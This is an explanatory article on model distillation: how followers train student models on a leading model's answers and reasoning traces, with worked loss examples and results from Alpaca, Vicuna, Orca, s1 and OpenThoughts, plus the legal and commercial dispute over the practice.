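# Training on a Leading AI Model's Outputs as a Way for Rivals to Catch Up

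## What it means to train on a rival's outputs

Distillation, in machine learning, means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers have long used the technique to turn their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Since 2023, companies have also used it in a more contentious way, by paying for access to a competitor's stronger model, asking it a great many questions, and training their own models on the answers.

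Training on a rival's outputs can affect how long any developer stays ahead. The developer of the most capable model (the leader) has spent heavily on computing power and research, and part of what it gets in return is a lead, measured in months or in points on a capability index, over the developers trying to catch up (the followers). If a follower can take over much of that progress by training on text that the leader sells to the public, the lead shrinks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a commercial stake in the matter, claims in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities this way for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models at the institute Ai2, responded to that claim in his newsletter, Interconnects. In *How much does distillation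 really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he grants that distillation can bring very large gains in particular skills, but doubts that it is crucial to what Chinese developers have achieved, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It calculates the probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

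Developers usually train a model in three stages. In pretraining, which comes first and usually takes longest, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Text generated by the model being trained is called on-policy data, so a rival's text can never be on-policy. Real recipes have more steps. GLM-5, a Chinese model released in February 2026, went from a base model through SFT to three successive rounds of RL, according to a survey by Interconnects. Distillation mostly happens after pretraining, so a follower still needs a base model, either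 its own or somebody else's.

Customers of a leading model normally have no access to its weights. They use it in a chat window or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive text. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. A student model can learn much more per example from an open-weight model, for reasons related to the original meaning of distillation.

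### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Training one model on another's outputs began as a way to save computing power. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, replaced large ensembles (groups of models that answer jointly) with smaller, faster models, usually without much loss in performance. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) traces the term "knowledge distillation" to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. In their version, the model being trained, called the student, learns to match the probabilities that the original model, called the teacher, gives to all possible answers, including the wrong ones. The probabilities of wrong answers reflect what the teacher has learned about how things resemble each other. For example, a good image classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but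 it gives that mistake a far higher probability than mistaking the BMW for a carrot.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the teacher's probabilities and Q for the student's, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) × ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

where the sum runs over every candidate word w. It equals zero when the two distributions agree exactly and is positive otherwise. Suppose that the text so far is "Take this medicine with" and that only three words can follow:

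| Next word | Teacher, P | Student, Q | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.243 |
| water | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.122 |
| milk | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.139 |

The last column adds up to a loss of 0.226. Training then moves the score behind each word in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's: "food" goes up by 0.20 and "water" by 0.10, while "milk" goes down by 0.30, all multiplied by a small step size. One example has corrected all three words in the right direction. (Hinton and colleagues write the loss as a cross-entropy, −Σ P(w) × ln Q(w). That is the KL divergence plus a constant, the teacher's own uncertainty, which the student cannot change, so the corrections are identical.)

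They also soften the probabilities by dividing both models' scores by a number T above 1, called the temperature. This flattens the distributions, so small probabilities weigh more in the loss. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

The effect can be large. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the softened probabilities of a bigger network, which made 67. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted a single number in the student, tuning it on the test set, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had presumably learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

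### Learning from the text alone

A rival with an API key to a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude can obtain only text, with no access to the probabilities or anything else inside the model, according to *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Distillation under that constraint is called black-box distillation, and its standard method comes from machine translation.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, proposed three steps: train a teacher, let it translate every sentence in the training set, and train the student on those translations. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y of n tokens, the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer under the student:

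−ln Q(y | x) = −[ ln Q(y₁ | x) + ln Q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln Q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

This is the same loss as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the teacher model writes the example answers. The same method produced Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chatbots from 2023, and it requires only text from the teacher.

A follower that sees only the words the teacher writes has the same target as one that sees the full distribution, but a much noisier view of it. If the teacher in the medicine example happens to write "food", the student's loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92, and the corrections are +0.60 for "food", −0.20 for "water" and −0.40 for "milk". The correction for "water" has the wrong sign, because the student's probability for that word was already too low and training lowers it further. Over many draws the errors cancel, and the average corrections match the +0.20, +0.10 and −0.30 from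 the full distribution. But ten draws would miss "milk" altogether about 35% of the time, and in a long answer the follower rarely gets ten draws from the same starting point. Very small probabilities, like those that taught the digit network about 3s, would almost never show up in the samples.

A speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues gives some idea of how much a follower loses by seeing only a rival model's outputs and not the probabilities behind them. Their model classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly after training on the whole dataset. With 3% of the data, it reached 44.5% when trained on single correct labels and 57.0% when trained on the probabilities from a model trained on the whole dataset. The gap shows how much more information a probability distribution can carry than a single label, though the match with the follower's situation is imperfect because these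 labels were true answers, not samples from a teacher model.

In translation, however, text alone worked better than this would suggest. From English to German, the most probable translation that Kim and Rush could find with little computation held on average just 1.3% of the teacher's probability. A student trained on such text still scored 19.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The same student scored 17.6 after ordinary training and 17.7 when trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, while the teacher, which had more than twice as many parameters, scored 19.5. From Thai to English, training on text and matching probabilities word by word came out about equal. Kim and Rush's explanation is that a small student does better to learn what the teacher would most likely write than to use its limited capacity on everything the teacher might write. The student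 trained on text learned a narrower range of translations, so it was much worse at predicting the human translations in the test set, even though its own translations were better.

I would not carry that result over to a chatbot without some discount.

There are many good answers to an open question but only a few good translations of a sentence. Kim and Rush also searched for the most probable text, whereas an API normally returns a randomly sampled response.

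The follower also can't have the teacher judge the student's own writing. During training the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, and early mistakes lead to later ones. A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities can let the student write and have the teacher score each token, but a follower can't do this through a text-only API. Chen and colleagues partly worked around this by collecting the student's answers once, before training, pairing each with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, and training the student to prefer the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and four small students, this matched or beat the best earlier methods in 15 of 16 comparisons.

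### Whose model the teacher is

The training calculations are the same whoever owns the teacher model, but a developer that distils its own model has both permission and access. Anthropic describes this internal distillation as routine among leading developers. The distilled model can even become the flagship. Lambert's newsletter credits internal distillation for much of the period when the smaller Claude Sonnet was Anthropic's flagship ahead of the larger Opus. Developers also distil between stages of a single project. For MAI-Thinking-1, the developer trained three specialists by RL, then merged their skills through SFT on their reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer.

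Distilling another developer's open-weight model gives the follower nearly the same technical access as distilling its own, since it runs the teacher on its own machines and can see every probability the teacher assigns. Nvidia's Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them.

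The contested case is training on the outputs of a rival's closed model in breach of its terms of service. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's are similar, according to a Reuters investigation reported in Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that distillation is nevertheless "not obviously illegal" in the United States. Copyright there requires a human author, so it does not cover a model's answers. A provider can sue a customer for breach of contract, but the contract does not bind a third party that buys the answers from a broker. Trade secret law might help providers. In a case about a bot that scraped 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, an appeals court held that the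 scale of the collection could make it improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. No ruling has yet settled whether the same reasoning applies to a customer who stays within the access the provider sold.

Providers have also seldom enforced these terms. Lambert wrote in May 2026 that he knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting corporate accounts before the recent action against Chinese companies. He added that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources had very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree.

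That history is one reason Lambert objects to the vocabulary. Anthropic speaks of "distillation attacks", and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* uses "adversarial" for the unauthorised kind. Lambert would call the offending conduct jailbreaking or abuse, because he thinks the wrong lies in the false identities and the extraction of hidden reasoning. He fears that the harsher terms will discredit a technique that academics and small companies depend on. OpenAI objects more broadly that a student model can acquire dangerous capabilities without the teacher's safeguards, a danger that does not depend on how the rival obtained the text.

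Lambert also argues that most of what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has generated, because a rival with only API access cannot match the teacher model's probabilities. But according to *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026), the original 2006 method also trained students on synthetic data from the teacher, and Hinton later introduced the matching of probabilities. Lambert acknowledges in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* that the broad sense of "distillation" has prevailed in everyday use.

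The boundary of that broad sense is hard to draw. A developer might use a GPT model to write training data for a small program that converts PDF files into clean text, run that program over a huge collection of documents, and train a new model from scratch on the resulting text. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT but does not answer the question.

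## Alpaca, Vicuna and the first test of imitation

In the spring of 2023, distilling commercial chatbots became a popular academic project. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of base models, for non-commercial use, and several university groups tried to teach them to follow instructions by training them on answers from OpenAI's models.

### How Stanford made Alpaca

A follower needs questions before it can collect answers, and writing tens of thousands by hand is slow. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) had used a language model to write them. The researchers started with 175 tasks they had written themselves, each with an example answer. They repeatedly prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions, six from this list and two that the model had generated earlier, and had it add new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an example input and answer for each new instruction. A filter dropped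 instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones, and the rest went into the pool for the next round.

The process produced 52,445 instructions. One author checked a sample of 200 and found that only 54% were valid in every part. Even so, training GPT-3 on this data brought it within five percentage points of an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, in the authors' own ratings.

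GPT-3 was both teacher and student in that work. In a side experiment, a stronger OpenAI model rewrote all the answers, and the student trained on the new answers did 10% better.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger teacher from the start. The Stanford group used the same 175 seed tasks to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write more instructions and answer them, which produced 52,000 examples for less than $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on those examples, which took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

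Five of the Stanford researchers who built Alpaca compared it with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on everyday requests such as writing emails, without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the group, who acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. They also observed that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974. Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because of OpenAI's existing terms on competing models.

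### Vicuna and its 90%

Later that March, a team from several universities gathered ChatGPT's outputs without using the API. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes collecting about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. The team split long conversations into pieces and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the data. They computed the loss only on the chatbot's replies, so the model learned to answer users and not to imitate them. Training took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300.

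These prices exclude the cost of pretraining the base models. By LMSYS's figures, Meta used 82,000 GPU-hours to pretrain LLaMA 7B and 135,000 to pretrain LLaMA 13B. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours and Vicuna's about 190, so pretraining took roughly 3,400 times as much computing time as fine-tuning for Alpaca and 700 times as much for Vicuna.

LMSYS announced that Vicuna had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, including role-play, estimation problems and coding. For each question, they put Vicuna's answer and another model's into one prompt, and GPT-4 gave each a score out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

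The ratio of two models' scores is a poor measure of their relative ability. LLaMA 13B without fine-tuning, which often fails to follow instructions at all, scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694. By the same arithmetic, it had 74% of Vicuna's quality. Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which other model's answers GPT-4 graded alongside Vicuna's.

LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at marking maths and code. Members of the team then studied the method more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. In 14 of 20 trials on maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. Yet it agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where neither called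 a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. GPT-4 was therefore a fair stand-in for human preference, but it remained unclear whether people's preferences reflect a model's abilities.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The two kinds of test give very different pictures of what Vicuna had gained:

| | LLaMA 13B | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 | Share of the gap closed |
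|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's marks for open-ended answers (out of 10) | 2.61 | 6.39 | 7.94 | 71% |
| MMLU (% correct) | 47.0 | 52.1 | 70.0 | 22% |

### Testing the promise

By May 2023 many people in the technology industry believed that closed models would soon lose their advantage over open ones, according to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). To test this, the Berkeley group trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT, using datasets ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the text came from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, and the group added ChatGPT answers from a research collection and public chat servers.

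About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Larger student models got better ratings, but adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings.

The group then tested problem-solving, factual knowledge and coding on benchmarks with known answers: MMLU, Natural Questions (factual questions of the kind covered in Wikipedia) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). On all three, the students trained on the broad mix of conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, and training on more data did not help.

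Copying one narrow skill went much better. The group had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the manner of Natural Questions and trained separate students on those alone:

| Natural Questions score | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| After broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

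The larger student closed 7 of the 11 points between its base model and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from the format of its answers. An answer on Natural Questions earns credit only if it exactly matches the reference answer, so a student that has learned to reply in paragraphs can lose points for facts it knows, and practice in short answers can recover them. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the format of the tests.

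### Why the raters were misled

Crowd workers judged answers largely by features that the students had copied well. Gudibande and colleagues measured this by comparing each student's answer with a ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. They also compared ChatGPT with itself, by sampling a second answer, to see how close a perfect imitation could be expected to come:

| | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
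|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

One prompt asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the student both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject and has little time to look it up sees two confident, well-organised answers. The group had also removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers could not review them reliably, so the raters did not judge answers in one of the students' weakest areas.

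GPT-4 showed the same pattern as the human raters. In a separate study of training data, *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's preferences among 13B models correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. They doubt that GPT-4 was just counting tokens, since it does well on other tasks, but a student model could clearly gain a lot by writing longer answers. Alpaca's results also changed with the judge. The Stanford team had found it level with text-davinci-003. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained a larger LLaMA on the same Alpaca data and used GPT-4 as the judge on a longer list of prompts, their model beat text-davinci-003 only 21.9% of the time.

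Style probably takes little data to copy because nearly every ChatGPT answer in the training set shows ChatGPT's tone and layout, whereas a particular fact about Tanzania may come up once or never. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-4 gave 5.95 out of 10 to a 7B student they trained on 3,000 selected conversations, and 6.00 to one trained on 77 times as many tokens.

### Why a better base model helped more

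Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model steadily raised scores on the same tests where extra imitation data had not. They argued that a model gets most of its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on what it already has. LLaMA 13B had read about a trillion tokens in pretraining, more than 6,000 times the largest imitation set. They argued that matching ChatGPT broadly from such a base would take an enormous and very diverse collection of outputs, closer in scale to pretraining.

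They also said imitation might do harm, a view they took from John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and others. Suppose the teacher correctly names the author of an obscure book that the student has never encountered. Training on that answer makes the student more likely to give the right name for that book, but many such examples also teach it to guess when it has no basis for an answer.

Size was only a proxy for the quality of the base model in these experiments. Wang, Ivison and colleagues came closer to isolating quality by taking four base models of nearly the same size and training each on an identical mix of human-written and GPT-written examples. The average is over six tests:

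| Base model | Tokens read in pretraining | Average score after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

The table shows that identical imitation data can lead to very different student models. Because the four models differ in more than the length of their pretraining, we can't tell from the table how much each extra pretraining token helped.

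### What followed for a leader and its rivals

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company can build and protect a lead by pretraining a strong base model, because a rival with a much weaker base gains little from training on its outputs. They thought companies fine-tuning somebody else's base model on private data were more vulnerable. If two developers have equally capable base models, either can easily copy the other's persona and behaviour without paying people to write training examples.

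Students trained on more ChatGPT text also produced less toxic language, because they learned to decline the requests that ChatGPT declined. On another toxicity test, Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that training LLaMA 7B on ShareGPT conversations cut its share of toxic outputs from 85.4% to 5.5%. These results weaken OpenAI's complaint that distilled models lack the teacher's safeguards, but only for offensive language. Neither group tested whether a student would refuse to help with something dangerous, or whether it would still refuse requests if a developer filtered refusals out of the training data.

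The case against imitation therefore applied mainly to followers with weak base models. Gudibande and colleagues also noted that they had used only supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and simple ways of collecting them. Using the teacher in reinforcement learning, or choosing the questions more carefully, might have worked better.

### Dissent, and Microsoft's Orca

Wang, Ivison and colleagues agreed that imitation had not brought open models close to ChatGPT, but they objected to the idea that students learn only style. Their results for LLaMA 13B depended heavily on the training data:

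| | LLaMA 13B | With Alpaca's data | With ShareGPT data | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 67.9 |
| School maths | 14.5 | 9.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 |
| Coding | 28.6 | 29.9 | 34.1 | 88.4 |

Training on ShareGPT conversations closed about a quarter of the gap on MMLU, a fifth in school maths and less than a tenth in coding. On a multilingual test, both datasets made the model worse. Zheng and colleagues also found that ShareGPT data raised MMLU scores, and that more of it raised them further. Their 7B student went from 35.2 to 37.3 with the 3,000 selected conversations and to 47.1 with the full set. These gains conflict with the flat results at Berkeley, perhaps partly because the full set came to 370 million training tokens, more than twice Berkeley's maximum.

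In *Orca*, published in June 2023, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft argued instead that earlier student models had learned from too little information, since an answer alone gives little indication of how the teacher model reached it. They took millions of tasks from a public collection called FLAN and added instructions telling the teacher to explain its answers, for instance by thinking step by step and justifying its response. ChatGPT answered 5 million of these prompts and GPT-4 answered 1 million. The team trained LLaMA 13B first on ChatGPT's explanations and then on GPT-4's.

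An explanation changes what the student model is trained to predict. If the teacher writes only "42", the student has to predict the result of a whole calculation in a single step, which it may only be able to do by memorising the answer. If the teacher writes out the calculation, each line follows from the previous one by a small step that a weaker model can learn and reuse on other problems.

On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7, Vicuna 23.3 and ChatGPT 48.9. On AGIEval, which draws on real entrance and professional exams, Orca scored 41.7, Vicuna 29.3 and ChatGPT 47.2. GPT-4 remained well ahead on both. Orca and Vicuna were both built on the 13B LLaMA, so that model evidently had more room for improvement than the Berkeley experiments suggested.

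It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the explanations. Orca was trained on millions of examples, compared with Vicuna's 70,000 conversations, and its FLAN tasks resemble academic benchmarks far more than casual chats do. Independent work does offer some support for the value of written reasoning. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on 100,000 examples with reasoning written by people, its score in school maths rose from 14.5 to 40.0, well above what ShareGPT data had achieved. Yet GPT-4 rated that model's open-ended answers above text-davinci-003's only 6% of the time. The model had gained ability without acquiring a style that GPT-4 rated highly, the reverse of what happened to many of the ChatGPT imitations.

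Research on reasoning models has since superseded part of the 2023 verdict. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a 7B student, no bigger than Alpaca, exceeded the limits of its base model's reasoning after training on a stronger model's long reasoning traces. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes the gains smaller models make from such training as dramatic. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, examine how far these newer students also rely on copied patterns. Later work also supports Gudibande and colleagues' expectation that the teacher's ability would roughly cap the student's. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* treats training on rivals' outputs mainly as a way to catch up, with little prospect of overtaking the leader by that method alone.

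## Training on the stronger model's written reasoning

Since late 2024, the most capable models have been reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Microsoft had to prompt ChatGPT and GPT-4 for the explanations in Orca's training data, but reasoning models produce their working by default. They have learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write whatever helps them reach a correct result, so their working also contains false starts, checks and corrections. A follower that trains on it gets examples of how to look for an answer as well as how to present one.

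### What the working adds to the answer

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, print a teacher's trace for a typical school problem. Jack drives 37,000 miles every four months, and the question is how far he drives in 9 years. A follower could store the teacher's response with or without the working:

| Form | Text that the student learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 999,000 |
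| Answer with working | A year has 12 ÷ 4 = 3 four-month periods. Jack drives 3 × 37,000 = 111,000 miles a year. In 9 years he drives 9 × 111,000 = 999,000 miles. |

Suppose the student has a 1% chance of writing 999,000 without any working, but an 80% chance of getting each line of the working right given the earlier lines. (These numbers are invented, and they treat a line as a single prediction.) Training on the answer alone gives a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.61, all of it from one number. That training makes 999,000 more likely after this question, but it hardly helps with the next problem, which has a different answer.

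When the example includes the working, the model assigns each of the three lines a probability of 80%, so the total loss is 3 × −ln 0.80, or 0.67. Each correction applies to a step the model can reuse, such as finding how many periods fit into a year. If training raises the probability of each line from 80% to 95%, the chance of getting all three right rises from 51% to 86%.

Written reasoning also helps to correct particular mistakes. A student model that forgets to convert months into years will multiply 37,000 by 9 and get 333,000. Training on the answer alone makes 333,000 less likely but doesn't show the model the missing conversion, which is in the first line of the written reasoning.

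A student model that has learned to write out its reasoning keeps an advantage on new questions. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it does more calculation when it writes a longer answer, and it can reread intermediate results in its own text.

Lambert thinks fine-tuning data without the teacher model's reasoning would be very hard to train on. Several leading developers now hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary of it, so the text that would help a rival most is the hardest to buy.

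### A thousand traces from Gemini

In most projects of this kind, the developer chooses questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the examples with wrong answers, and fine-tunes the student on the remaining traces and answers. Checking answers is easiest in maths, where a known solution often exists, and in programming, where a computer can run the code.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest approach that would work. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, over half maths problems from a single public collection, and added 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model, which at the time returned its reasoning through the API, wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. They then removed questions that overlapped with the tests they planned to use.

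Most of their effort went into cutting this pool down to 1,000 examples. They dropped failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. They had two open-weight models try the questions and dropped any that either could already solve, which left 24,496. Then they sorted the remainder by field, picked a field at random, picked a question from it with a preference for long traces, and repeated the process. (They took 384 of the 1,000 directly from collections they considered especially good.)

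The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on traces | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After 1,000 random traces | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| After the 1,000 selected traces | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| After all 59,000 traces | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

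AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students, MATH500 is a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond consists of science questions at doctoral level. AIME has only 30 problems, so the large gain in its column is a rise from 8 correct answers to 15 after the student trained on the selected traces. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for the selection, and yielded one more correct answer. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the whole pool and the selection runs from 13 percentage points worse to 20 better, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain from the extra data.

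Muennighoff and colleagues also made the trained student reason for longer. Whenever it was about to stop, they blocked the ending and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. This brought its AIME score to 56.7%, or 17 problems, compared with 18 for Gemini.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples can have such a large effect because the trillions of tokens used to pretrain the student already included a great deal of reasoning, and fine-tuning merely activates an ability the model already has. The MATH500 column fits this explanation, since the student scored 84% before it was trained on any traces. Gudibande and colleagues made much the same argument about imitation in 2023, but base models are now far stronger, so a small amount of fine-tuning can bring out more.

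Muennighoff and colleagues also kept traces with wrong answers, because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning and not just correct solutions. An AI grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces correct.

### A million traces from an open model

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the recipe one step at a time in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. For each variant, they produced 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter student (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), and averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, programming and science.

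The choice of questions mattered a lot. The student averaged 38.8 when trained on programming questions from the best of 27 sources and 21.6 when trained on those from the worst. Questions written by a model did about as well as questions written by people. More variety did not always help. A mix of the two best programming sources scored 41.3, while a mix of sixteen scored 36.4. Selecting hard questions also helped, either by asking a model to rate their difficulty or by keeping those that drew the longest responses.

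Good questions therefore seem to be the main thing in short supply, and Lambert reports the same from industry. He estimates that typical fine-tuning sets contain around a million prompts and says that finding them is now often the hardest part. Guha and colleagues partly got around the shortage by asking the teacher each question 16 times and training on all 16 responses, which worked about as well as using more questions with fewer responses each.

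Discarding wrong answers did not clearly help. For maths, the group generated 63,200 responses and compared several ways of keeping half of them. The student's average score was 41.6 when trained on a random half, 40.0 when trained on a half that GPT had checked for correctness, and 41.9 when trained on everything. One possible reason is that a trace with a wrong ending can still contain many sound steps. Another is that checking removes examples mainly from the hardest questions, from which the student learns the most. A follower can apparently skip the checking, at least for a student of this size.

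The final dataset has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in maths, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Each question has 16 responses, so the dataset covers only about 75,000 questions. The table compares the resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, with the model it started from and with a student of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its R1 model. The group measured all the scores itself.

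| | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench, later problems | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.0 | 16.3 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek's student | 38.0 | 34.5 | 33.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 53.3 | 51.7 | 53.7 |

Guha and colleagues settled the recipe before they looked at the first two tests, so they can't have tuned it to those tests.

More data helped here, unlike in the s1 experiment. Each variant of the recipe improved as the group went from 316 examples to 31,600. The project's successive 7B students scored 12.7 on AIME 2025 with 17,000 traces, 25.3 with 114,000 and 38.7 with a million. The later rise to 53.3 came with only a fifth more data, so better questions and a different teacher must account for much of it. The two projects don't really contradict each other, because Muennighoff and colleagues used a student more than four times as large, compared a careful selection with an unselected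 pool, and measured the difference on very few problems.

### How much of the gain comes from writing out steps

Neither project trained a student on the answers alone, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the traces. Allouah and colleagues compared training with and without traces in May 2026. Their student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model from Meta, and their teachers were mid-sized commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems like the one about Jack, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

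| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, the student scored about 50 points higher after training on the traces than after training on question-and-answer pairs. Much of that gap probably arose because the traces got the student to write out its steps, rather than because mathematical ability leaked from the commercial models. The untrained student solved about 10 of 1,319 problems, which is too few to be a fair measure of its arithmetic, since a base model has no particular tendency to work through a problem and then mark a final answer for the grader to find. Training on question-and-answer pairs taught the student what an answer should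 look like, but also taught it to give one immediately.

A student can learn that habit from many sources. In the main experiments of the same paper, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After training on its traces, the same student scored about 57% on GSM8K, slightly higher than with any of the three commercial teachers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues had found with LLaMA in 2023 that reasoning written by people works too.

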